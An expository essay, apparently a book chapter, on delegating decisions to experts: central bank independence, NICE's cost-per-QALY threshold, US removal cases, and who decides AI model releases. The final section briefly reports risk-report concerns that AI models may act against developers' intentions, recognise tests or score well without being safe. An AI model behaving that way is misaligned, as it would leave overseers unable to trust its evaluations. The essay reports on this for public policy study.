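Voters don't elect central bank governors, so research on central banks compares appointed officials who have more or less protection from politicians. In the early 1990s economists began scoring central banks' legal independence by reading the laws that governed them. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Hendrickson (2026) says in *Should Central Banks Be Independent?* that people still cite this correlation as if it settled the matter.

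The link between central bank independence and low inflation has not held up well among rich countries. By the early 2000s many of them had similarly low inflation, although their central banks' independence scores differed widely. Hendrickson describes two attempts to find out which kind of independence matters. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer found in the 1990s that inflation was lower where central banks could choose their own means, but not where they could also choose their own goals. Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury later found a similar pattern, and no evidence that keeping politicians out of setting goals and choosing personnel helps. Their paper, *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, supports political accountability for both, but calls any retreat from operational independence "a serious mistake".

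Another objection is that public dislike of inflation may cause both low inflation and an independent central bank. Two economists summed up this view in 1996 by saying that "every society gets the central bank it deserves". Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, when prices doubled every few days, had good reason to want a strong central bank. They would also have punished any government that let prices rise, whatever the law said. If this view is right, copying Germany's law in a country whose voters worry less about inflation might achieve very little.

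One way to deal with this is to follow each country over time, since a lasting national attitude can't explain a change. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) did this in *Long run inflation*, using central bank laws and inflation in 134 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from 0.25 to 0.75 on their index of central bank independence, which runs from 0 to 1, eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 points in developing countries.

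Most of the effect comes later, because inflation this year depends partly on inflation in earlier years. If *persistence* is the total share that carries over, then

eventual fall = first-year fall ÷ (1 − persistence)

For advanced economies, persistence is about 0.65 and the first-year fall works out at about 1.3 points, so the long-run fall is about 3.7 points (1.3 ÷ 0.35). Countries may need about ten years to get the full benefit.

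Following countries over time removes only the effect of attitudes that stay the same. A public that has just suffered high inflation may demand both a new central bank law and a smaller budget deficit. Athanasopoulos and colleagues adjust for past inflation and public debt. They get similar results when they use a country's earlier laws, its neighbours' laws and whether it recently had a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to predict how independent its central bank is. However, the IMF usually asks borrowers to cut their deficits too, which can lower inflation whatever happens to the central bank.

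A central bank's legal independence may also be a poor guide to its independence in practice. EconoFact, which publishes economists' policy briefings, notes that Argentina's and Türkiye's central banks scored higher for legal independence than New Zealand's. Yet in January 2010 Argentina's president dismissed the central bank's governor for refusing to spend the bank's reserves on the country's foreign debt. Inflation, already above 20%, passed 50% by the end of the decade. Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* criticises the statistical studies for overlooking independence in practice. This is a fair criticism of the index, but examples like Argentina's suggest that independence in practice matters a good deal.

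Reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians may encourage politicians to interfere in other ways. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments had chosen particular governors. They found that political appointments had become more common since the 1980s, especially after such reforms, and were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* calls this shift to other kinds of interference a "seesaw effect". It cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection.

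### What political pressure does

Newer studies try to measure political pressure directly. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon's administration accounts for 160 of them and Bill Clinton's for 6. A meeting is not always evidence of pressure, because a president may just want advice during a recession.

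Drechsel therefore relied on an episode in which the motive is well documented. In late 1971 Nixon wanted lower interest rates to help him win the election of November 1972, and he met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters. In a conversation Nixon secretly recorded in February 1972, he told Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April", but warned that what happened before then could hurt them in November. Burns never wrote in his diary that he gave in. But before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee were for tighter policy than Burns got, while 12 of the 17 after it were for easier policy.

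Drechsel used a statistical model to identify political pressure shocks, when meetings increased, interest rates fell and prices rose. The model was restricted so that such a shock explains most of the jump in meetings in late 1971. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7% a year, with little sign of any gain in output or employment.

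The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the size and persistence of the rise are findings. A more serious problem is that much else happened in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold. When Drechsel left out the data on meetings and looked for any inflationary shock that year, he found only a brief rise in prices. He got results similar to his main ones when he also used Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. This makes the explanation more convincing, although the evidence still comes from only two presidents.

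Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026). They set aside changes that followed the normal rules without any reported friction or favouritism. For the others, all three economists read the news coverage and judged whether the motive was political. For example, they classified India's 2016 change as political because Raghuram Rajan left after public attacks and without the extension that governors usually received.

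After political changes, interest rates fell and inflation rose. The effects were stronger when the new central bank governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate policy with the government's budget. Within two years in those cases, people's long-term expectations of inflation rose by a percentage point more than in comparable countries. They did not change when the new governor was orthodox.

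These results depend on how the researchers judged motives, and political changes were concentrated in a few countries. Governments may also replace a governor because they expect economic trouble that could itself affect inflation. Bolhuis and colleagues adjust for earlier economic trends and check that expectations of looser budgets don't explain the results, but they can't account for everything a government knew.

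Unlike Drechsel, they found that economic growth rose for a while. The results may differ because many of the countries they studied are emerging markets, or because replacing a governor is different from putting pressure on one. If Drechsel is right, political pressure raises prices with no general benefit, which nearly everyone would call a bad policy. If it also brings faster growth, the judgement depends partly on how much weight people give to jobs and how much to savings.

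### What citizens say they want

Many people like the idea of experts making decisions, at least when asked about it in general terms. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, decide what is best for the country. In the median country, 58% called it a good way to govern. The median in a 2017 survey of 38 countries was 49%, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the medians alone don't show how much opinion changed.

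In the same 2023 survey, a median of 77% called representative democracy good. In a country where exactly 77% approved of representative democracy and 58% approved of rule by experts, at least 35% must have approved of both. Respondents rated each system separately, so the poll doesn't show how many would give up electing their decision-makers to have experts instead. A question that made them choose might produce a very different result.

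How a question describes each side also matters. Pew's question describes experts as doing what they think is best for the country, which assumes good motives, and mentions only elected officials as those they would replace. In a 1998 American survey, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse asked whether government would run better if independent experts made decisions instead of "politicians or the people". Only 31% agreed. The surveys are too far apart in time and place to isolate the effect of the wording, but the older question makes it clearer that respondents would lose their own say.

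Neither question specifies what the experts would do. The political scientist Eri Bertsou has asked Europeans about separate stages of policymaking, and found particularly strong support for having independent experts design policies and carry them out. Someone who wants experts to design a pension reform may still want parliament to vote on it, and a general question about rule by experts would not capture this preference.

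Some support for experts probably comes from dissatisfaction with politicians. Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella found in 2017 that Europeans who trusted political institutions less were more favourable to expert decision-making. Their support might fall if experts held power and made unpopular decisions.

Even a large and steady majority for expert rule would not show that experts decide better. It would also do little to answer Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. People can consent to let someone else decide, but saying yes to a pollster is much weaker than consent, because nobody has told the respondents which decisions they would be giving up or how they could take them back.

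## Elected bodies that set goals and expert bodies that choose means

Most governments already divide decisions between experts and politicians. Experts might design a pension reform, for example, and parliament might vote on it. Sometimes experts advise and politicians decide, as with the Welsh speed limit. Sometimes politicians set a goal and leave experts to pursue it, as when a parliament gives its central bank an inflation target. Sometimes experts decide unless a politician overrules them.

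In 2008 Britain's Office of Fair Trading found that Lloyds TSB's takeover of a rival bank, HBOS, might substantially reduce competition. The business secretary, Peter Mandelson, overrode this concern and let the takeover go ahead because he thought the stability of the financial system mattered more. The public could see that the decision was his. But the power to override experts can also affect decisions when nobody uses it, because experts who expect to be overridden may give politicians what they want in advance.

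An expert body has *instrument independence* if it can choose how to reach a target that others set, and *goal independence* if it can choose the target too. The difference is one of degree. Congress requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant inflation of 2%. It also decides how much unemployment to risk to reach that target.

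### How experts and politicians work together

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three models of the relationship between experts and politicians in a 1960s essay, *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*. In the *decisionistic* model, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. Habermas associated it with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought reasoning could not settle a choice between ultimate values. In the *technocratic* model, experts work out what the situation requires and politicians do little more than approve it. In the *pragmatistic* model, experts and politicians keep talking, and each side may change its mind as it learns from the other.

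Suppose a town has flooded twice in ten years. Under the decisionistic model, the council tells its engineers to prevent any further flooding, and they design a wall. Under the technocratic model, the engineers calculate which height gives the best return on its cost, and the council signs the contract. Under the pragmatistic model, the engineers tell the council that a wall high enough for any flood would cost £40 million and hide the river, while one that fails about once in fifty years would cost £6 million. The councillors may then realise that they would accept some risk of flooding.

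Habermas preferred the pragmatistic model and wanted the public to join the discussion, though he doubted it could while governments kept so much research secret. The model avoids the main weakness of Christiano's division of labour, which is that people often care about the means as well as the ends. But after months of discussion, nobody may be able to tell who decided on the wall. The council can reduce this problem by voting in public on a written list of options after talking to its engineers as much as it likes.

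Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, considers how experts should present such a list. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he imagines a stranger in town who asks where to eat. An *issue advocate* recommends one restaurant. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* describes all the restaurants and leaves the stranger to choose. Similarly, a traffic researcher could campaign for a 20mph limit, or tell ministers what to expect from a 20mph limit on every street, one near schools only, and stricter enforcement of the old limit.

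Pielke thinks both roles are legitimate. He objects to *stealth advocacy*, in which experts present the policy they prefer as if it followed from the science. This makes it hard for a minister to disagree without seeming to deny the facts.

An honest broker still has to decide which options are worth listing. The American vaccine committee, for example, eventually compromised by splitting two groups that the original plans had treated as units. Pielke expects a committee with varied views to do this better than one person, which seems right because members can notice options that others would leave out.

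### Following the science

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers made their own decisions while saying that they were "following the science", which describes something like Habermas's technocratic model. In August 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals without first consulting the government's chief medical and scientific advisers. The next month SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, proposed that ministers consider a short lockdown (a "circuit breaker"). Ministers decided against it, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November.

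The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 found that the slogan had misled the public about who was deciding. It also concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened the second lockdown or made it unnecessary. Ministers may have had respectable reasons for refusing one, since SAGE's job was to advise on the disease, not to weigh it against lost schooling and jobs. But the slogan gave them little reason to explain how they had weighed these harms.

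The Inquiry thought SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by failing to state clear objectives. An epidemiologist cannot say which restrictions are best without knowing whether ministers most want to prevent deaths, keep hospitals from filling up or keep schools open. If advisers have to guess the aim, they end up partly choosing it themselves. If ministers can't settle on an aim in a crisis, advisers can at least show what each restriction would do for each one.

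The Inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly and paying more attention to how restrictions affect different people. Both changes should improve the advice, but a future minister could still use it to avoid responsibility for a decision.

### When to hand over a power

Advice leaves politicians in charge, so a government that delegates the decision itself needs a stronger justification. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to say when delegation is legitimate in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would give a power to officials protected from day-to-day politics only under certain conditions, of which four matter most here:

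- *The goal can be stated and monitored.* Otherwise the officials end up choosing the goal themselves, and nobody can tell whether they are achieving it.
- *Public preferences are settled.* If opinion is still changing, a fixed mandate will soon be out of date.
- *Politicians have a commitment problem.* They would be tempted to abandon a policy that most people want them to keep.
- *The officials will not have to make large distributional choices.* Elected people should decide who gains at whose expense.

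Tucker also wants good reason to think that the officials' tools will work, and a legislature able to oversee the officials. His conditions overlap with the predictions of Alesina and Tabellini's model. But he agrees with Pitkin that elected representatives should make the large choices about distribution, because he asks both what gives officials the right to decide and how well they do it.

### Britain's inflation target

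The Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, but the government sets the inflation target. The Bank therefore has instrument independence but not goal independence. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, confirms or changes the target at least once a year, and it has been 2% since December 2003. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee choose the interest rate, each with one vote. The Chancellor appoints four of them from outside the Bank. A Treasury official attends the committee's meetings but cannot vote.

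By law, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee must keep prices stable and, subject to that, support the government's policies for growth and employment. Parliament therefore made at least part of the value judgement itself, by ranking price stability above the other aims. Congress, by contrast, gave the Federal Reserve several aims without ranking them.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and how long that will take. The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still outside that range. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor sent a series of these letters but kept his job.

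Much of the inflation came from a jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and dismissing officials for bad luck would not make them better at setting rates, even if a milder consequence may seem weak for missing a target by nine points. Members of Parliament questioned the committee in public. The Bank also commissioned a review of its forecasting from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. He reported in 2024 that its forecasts had become less accurate, as had those of other central banks, and that some of its software was badly out of date. These consequences work mainly through officials' reputations, so they have little effect on officials who don't care about theirs.

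In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can also issue an order to take over setting interest rates. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power, perhaps because doing so would alarm investors.

Interest rates meet Tucker's conditions fairly well. Anyone can compare published inflation with the 2% target, most people dislike high inflation, and politicians have an obvious reason to cut rates before an election. It is less clear that interest rates meet the fourth condition, because a higher rate helps savers and hurts people with mortgages. Tucker answers that almost any policy has distributional *effects*, but his condition concerns distributional *choices*. The committee sets one rate for the whole country and does not decide that savers deserve more.

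### Bonds, house prices and taxpayers

That answer is harder to accept for what the Bank did next. By March 2009 it had cut its interest rate to 0.5% and thought it could not usefully go much lower. It began creating money to buy mostly government bonds from investors. These purchases, known as *quantitative easing*, pushed up bond prices and made long-term borrowing cheaper. Investors used the proceeds to buy other assets, whose prices also rose. The programme eventually reached £895 billion.

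The Bank of England's asset purchases benefited people who already owned assets. In 2012 the Bank estimated that the purchases had raised household wealth by more than £600 billion, and noted that the richest 5% of households held 40% of financial assets outside pensions. In a 2018 study, Bank economists found that looser monetary policy since the financial crisis had raised rich and poor households' wealth by broadly similar percentages, so standard measures of inequality hardly changed. But a 10% gain is worth £100,000 to a household with £1 million and £1,000 to one with £10,000. Whether that counts as more inequality depends on whether people care about the ratio between households' wealth or the difference in pounds.

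The fairest comparison is with what would have happened without the purchases. Unemployment would probably have been higher, and poorer people would have suffered most from that. On Tucker's distinction, the gains to the rich were an effect of trying to reach the target, not something the committee chose. That seems a reasonable defence of acting, but it doesn't show that buying bonds was the fairest way to act. A government could have sent money to every household instead, which the Bank had no authority to do.

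Other parts of the programme came closer to distributional choices. The Bank bought some companies' bonds, which lowered those companies' borrowing costs. In 2021 it began to favour companies doing more to cut their carbon emissions, but only after the Chancellor had added climate policy to its remit. An elected politician had therefore set the new goal, as the split between goals and means requires.

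Taxpayers carried the financial risk, because the Treasury had promised to cover any losses. It had received about £124 billion in profits by 2022, but has since had to pay the Bank large sums because interest rates rose. How much it pays each year depends partly on how fast the committee sells the bonds. Chancellors authorised the purchases and the guarantee in letters to the governor, without a separate vote in Parliament. In 2021 a House of Lords committee asked the government to publish the terms of the guarantee and the Bank to better explain how the purchases affected inequality.

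Tucker proposes that elected politicians agree in advance which assets a central bank may buy and who will bear the losses. Parliament could then debate the distributional effects before they happened, though the proposal would not remove them. But the next crisis may require something that nobody has listed.

### The price of a healthy year

England's health service has a limited budget, so money it spends on a new medicine can't go on nurses or operations. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), an expert body, decides which new medicines are worth their price. It measures their benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs:

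QALYs = years of life × quality of life

Quality is scored 1 for perfect health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Researchers get the scores by asking members of the public how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. If the typical answer is seven, the score is 0.7.

Suppose patients with a certain disease live for four years at a quality of 0.6 on current treatment, which gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 QALYs. With a new medicine they live for five years at 0.7, which gives 3.5. The medicine therefore adds 1.1 QALYs. If it costs £35,200 more than current treatment, then

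cost per QALY = £35,200 ÷ 1.1 = £32,000

For more than two decades, NICE compared this figure with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that NICE's committees normally recommended a medicine below the range. Within it, they also considered factors such as how innovative the medicine was and how uncertain the evidence was. They did not regard a medicine above £30,000 as cost-effective. The medicine in this example would have failed, but it might pass under the new range of £25,000 to £35,000.

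How much health the money would produce if spent elsewhere is a factual question. In 2015 economists at the University of York compared spending and health in different parts of England, and estimated that existing services produced a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, £35,200 would produce about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere, so if the NHS bought the medicine, other patients would lose more than twice as much health as its users gained. The estimate is uncertain because areas that spend more also differ in other ways, but even the old range is above this estimate. Paying more than £13,000 per QALY therefore needs some other justification, such as encouraging companies to develop medicines or giving priority to the very ill.

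### How ministers took over the threshold

The range rose by a quarter because the government decided to raise it, not because NICE had found new evidence about what the health service could afford. In December 2025 Britain agreed trade terms with the United States that removed the threat of American tariffs on British medicines. pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* describes the higher range as part of the same set of changes and reports that it should allow three to five more medicines, or new uses of medicines, each year.

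A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) acknowledges that the health secretary had no legal power to change the threshold, so ministers could not order the increase. NICE had a kind of goal independence that the Bank of England lacks, because it had chosen how much the country would pay for a year of healthy life. NICE agreed to apply the new range once a change in the regulations allowed it to.

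The government consulted the public for five weeks on taking a power to direct NICE. *Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) records 203 responses. Fifty-seven per cent disagreed that the power should cover only the standard threshold, but for opposite reasons. Many did not want ministers to have any such power, and 40% of the written answers mentioned political interference, but most of the businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. A larger share of respondents, 76%, opposed a second proposal, to end NICE's duty to consult when ministers change the threshold.

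Ministers went ahead with both proposals. They argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it determines how much of the health budget goes on new medicines. NICE keeps control of its other methods and still decides on each medicine. NICE accepted that in a tax-funded service, elected politicians should decide overall spending.

Tucker's conditions support roughly this split. Setting the threshold involves a large distributional choice between people who need new medicines and everyone else who uses the health service, and the public has no settled view of what a healthy year is worth. For single medicines, however, ministers have a serious commitment problem, because patients who might benefit from a cancer drug can appear on television, while nobody knows which patients would lose other care to pay for it. In 2011 the government set up a fund for cancer drugs that NICE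 had rejected or not yet assessed. A 2017 study examined 47 uses of these drugs and found evidence that patients lived longer in only 18 of them.

The line between public policy and method is less clear than the government suggests. Since 2022 NICE has counted each QALY as 1.2 or 1.7 QALYs if the disease is severe enough. With a weight of 1.2, the medicine in the example gains 1.32 QALYs at about £26,700 each, so it would have fallen within even the old range. NICE still decides how much extra to spend on the very ill. That is also a value judgement, and it can matter as much to a particular medicine as the decision ministers have taken over.

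Ministers may also have too few duties to explain their decisions. The official UK government impact assessment gave no figure for costs or benefits because the power would have no effect until ministers used it, although they already had a particular use in mind. A Chancellor who raised the inflation target to please a trading partner would face similar questions about whose interests the new target served.

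The regulations came into force on 24 March 2026 (UK government, 2026), and the new range applied from April. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, whether the American deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). They complained that there was no comprehensive impact assessment. Dearden announced a legal challenge in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026).

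In November the drug industry's trade body estimated that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That figure leaves out the patients who would lose care that the money would otherwise have funded. An analysis in the *British Medical Journal* estimated that the whole deal would cost almost £45 billion and lead to more than 229,000 avoidable deaths in England by 2036, as reported in the Workers Revolutionary Party's *Trump drug deal set to cost £45bn and 229,000 lives* (2026). That forecast depends heavily on what the health service would otherwise have done with the money, so it could be far too high.

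### Keeping expert bodies answerable

A mandate such as the 2% inflation target gives other people a standard for judging experts. Published reasons show whether the experts considered the right things. Courts can check whether the experts stayed within the law and treated people fairly, and someone may be able to dismiss them.

Courts can require expert bodies to show how they reached a decision without taking over the decision themselves. NICE restricted the use of some Alzheimer's drugs on the basis of a computer model, but gave the manufacturers only a version whose assumptions they could not change. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair because the companies could not test the model properly. The judges did not say whether the drugs were worth the money.

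Under a 1984 ruling in a case involving the oil company Chevron, American judges who found a law unclear had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The US Supreme Court abolished this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. The agency in that case had interpreted a fishing law as allowing it to make the owners of herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Judges can still learn from an agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

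The majority thought that interpreting laws was a job for judges. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan replied that many unclear laws raise questions that lawyers are badly placed to answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Both points have some force, since knowledge of biochemistry helps a great deal with the protein question but knowledge of fish does not help much in deciding who should pay an observer. Taking power from experts does not necessarily give it to voters, because, as Kagan also pointed out, agencies answer to an elected president while judges answer to nobody.

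### Dismissing a trade commissioner

Two years later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from an expert body, the Federal Trade Commission. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal without cause.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that officials are accountable to voters through the president, whom voters choose and who answers for the officials he can dismiss. "When power is exercised well, the people know whom to thank," he wrote, and when it is not, they know whom to dismiss. Roberts also doubted that protecting officials from dismissal keeps their agencies out of politics. He thought that officials who do not fear the president often become more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets and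 laws.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent describes a wider kind of accountability. Commissioners must follow the law Congress wrote, and the president could already choose their chair, influence their budget and remove them for doing the job badly. She noted that the commission's priorities had changed from one administration to the next, so elections did affect it. But fixed terms and protection from dismissal let commissioners use their own judgement in a particular case, so a company could expect a decision based on law and evidence rather than on whether it had pleased the president.

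The majority's chain makes it clear whom to blame, but a presidential election is a very imprecise way to express a view on competition policy. Besley and Coate's argument about electricity regulators applies here too, since a voter has one vote to cover competition, taxes, wars and everything else. The dissent's version makes it somewhat less clear whom to blame, but it protects against favouritism. That would be a bad trade if commissioners could ignore elections altogether, but Sotomayor's evidence suggests that they could not.

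Dismissal at will also weakens the other safeguards. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, but a president can now dismiss everyone from the other party, and by the time of the ruling only two Republicans remained. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that presidents now fully control these agencies, which can still make rules and judge cases. Congress had given them those powers partly because presidents could not fully control them. Gorsuch wants to return the powers to Congress and the courts.

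The commission did not fully meet Tucker's conditions for delegation. Its mandate is to prevent "unfair" competition and "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it has a lot of freedom to decide what those words mean. Congress could have dealt with this by setting a clearer goal, which would have made the commissioners easier to judge without changing the rules for dismissing them.

### Dismissing a central banker

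In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the US Supreme Court left Lisa Cook in her post as a Federal Reserve governor. President Trump had accused her of making false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. Five justices held that she was entitled to see the evidence and reply to it before he made a final decision.

The government had argued that only the president could judge what counted as "cause" for removing a governor. The court replied, citing *Loper Bright*, that judges must interpret the words themselves. That rule had reduced the power of expert agencies in 2024, but in this case it protected an expert from the president. The majority held that the cause must be substantial enough to show that a governor is unfit for the job, and cannot be an excuse for appointing someone the president likes better. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake against a governor, who would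 have that threat in mind when voting on interest rates.

Roberts wrote both opinions, and it is not obvious that they are consistent. Interest rates affect far more people than most competition cases do, so if voters need to know whom to blame for competition decisions, they would seem to need to know that for interest rates too. His main answer is that the first Congress created a national bank outside the president's control, and he regards the Federal Reserve as its successor. He adds that the founders knew how much damage even a suspicion of political interference could do to a currency. This is Tucker's commitment problem, and it is a better reason than the bank's history, but it could also apply to some of the agencies that have just lost their protection.

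The majority did not fully define "cause", as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes, so the president can try again to dismiss Lisa Cook. His administration has set a hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to appear before the White House committee hearing her case, because she thinks it has already decided. If the president dismisses her again, judges will have to decide whether an old mortgage application is a good enough reason. A governor who could be dismissed over weak accusations would have little more protection than a trade commissioner.

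## Who should decide about artificial intelligence

A central bank works under a law that sets its aims and specifies who may dismiss its governors, but no comparably definite law governs the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their managers largely decide whether to release a newly trained model, and governments are still debating when to overrule them.

### Four questions about releasing a model

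Suppose a new AI model writes software better than any earlier model and can also provide detailed information about viruses. Whether its maker may release it depends on what the model can do, how likely it is to cause serious harm, how much risk is acceptable, and who gains or loses.

Testers can partly answer the factual question of what an AI model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not find the limit of the model's abilities without harder tasks. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

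How likely the model is to cause serious harm is also a factual question, but a much harder one to answer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. Specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely, and part of the question may be trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense.

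How much risk is acceptable is a value question, and one company can't answer it sensibly alone. Suppose each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A company might accept that for a model that could speed up medical research. But if five companies each release eight such models, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

No company chose 3.9%. Only someone responsible for all the releases could decide whether it is too much.

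The last question is who gains from the release of an AI model and who bears the risk. Shareholders and customers gain, and so do patients if the model leads to new medicines. But someone who has never used an AI system could die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help, and nobody will have asked her whether the medicines were worth the risk.

### How companies and their reviewers answer them

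At present the company answers all four questions first. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: models acting against their developers' intentions where the stakes are high (*misalignment*), AI that automates AI research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe and pervasive unknown faults are very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it were wrong. The weaknesses it lists include the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

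These are mostly factual claims, but the thresholds that decide which abilities call for more caution are partly value judgements. Anthropic sets its own, and the August report describes changes to those for automated research and novel weapons. The changes may have been justified, but the company has the goal independence that Parliament withheld from the Bank of England. It also judges its own benefits to society. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a section on what the world gains from Anthropic being a leading AI company.

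Outside reviewers check some of this. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the first danger in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the risk may not stay low after the next large improvement in the models' abilities.

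Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. In November, METR had much better access for a study of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

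Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. The drug companies that won their case against NICE had a similar complaint about being unable to check its work. Anthropic had a better reason for withholding evidence than NICE did, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

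None of these reviewers can stop a release. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement behind this deadline is not binding, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors who depend on a company for future work have a reason to be lenient, as do officials who hope to work for an industry they regulate. The arrangement is safer if auditors can publish criticism and if other specialists can see enough evidence to tell good audits from bad ones.

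### What the American government can already do

In practice the American government has already restricted the release of an AI model. In spring 2026 a White House economic adviser suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and others in the White House resisted. Under the president's milder order in June, companies share models voluntarily. The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

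That same month the administration banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access, and that the voluntary system is voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) likewise calls it a de facto licensing system.

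An elected president oversees this system, so it has a democratic element that a company's own decision lacks. But voters can't easily judge what he does with it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it. In October Conner still could not say which models it covered, so nobody outside the process can tell how much risk the administration thinks is acceptable.

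### Two international panels that only advise

The United Nations has created an expert panel that may describe the choices about AI but not make them. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and their annual summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

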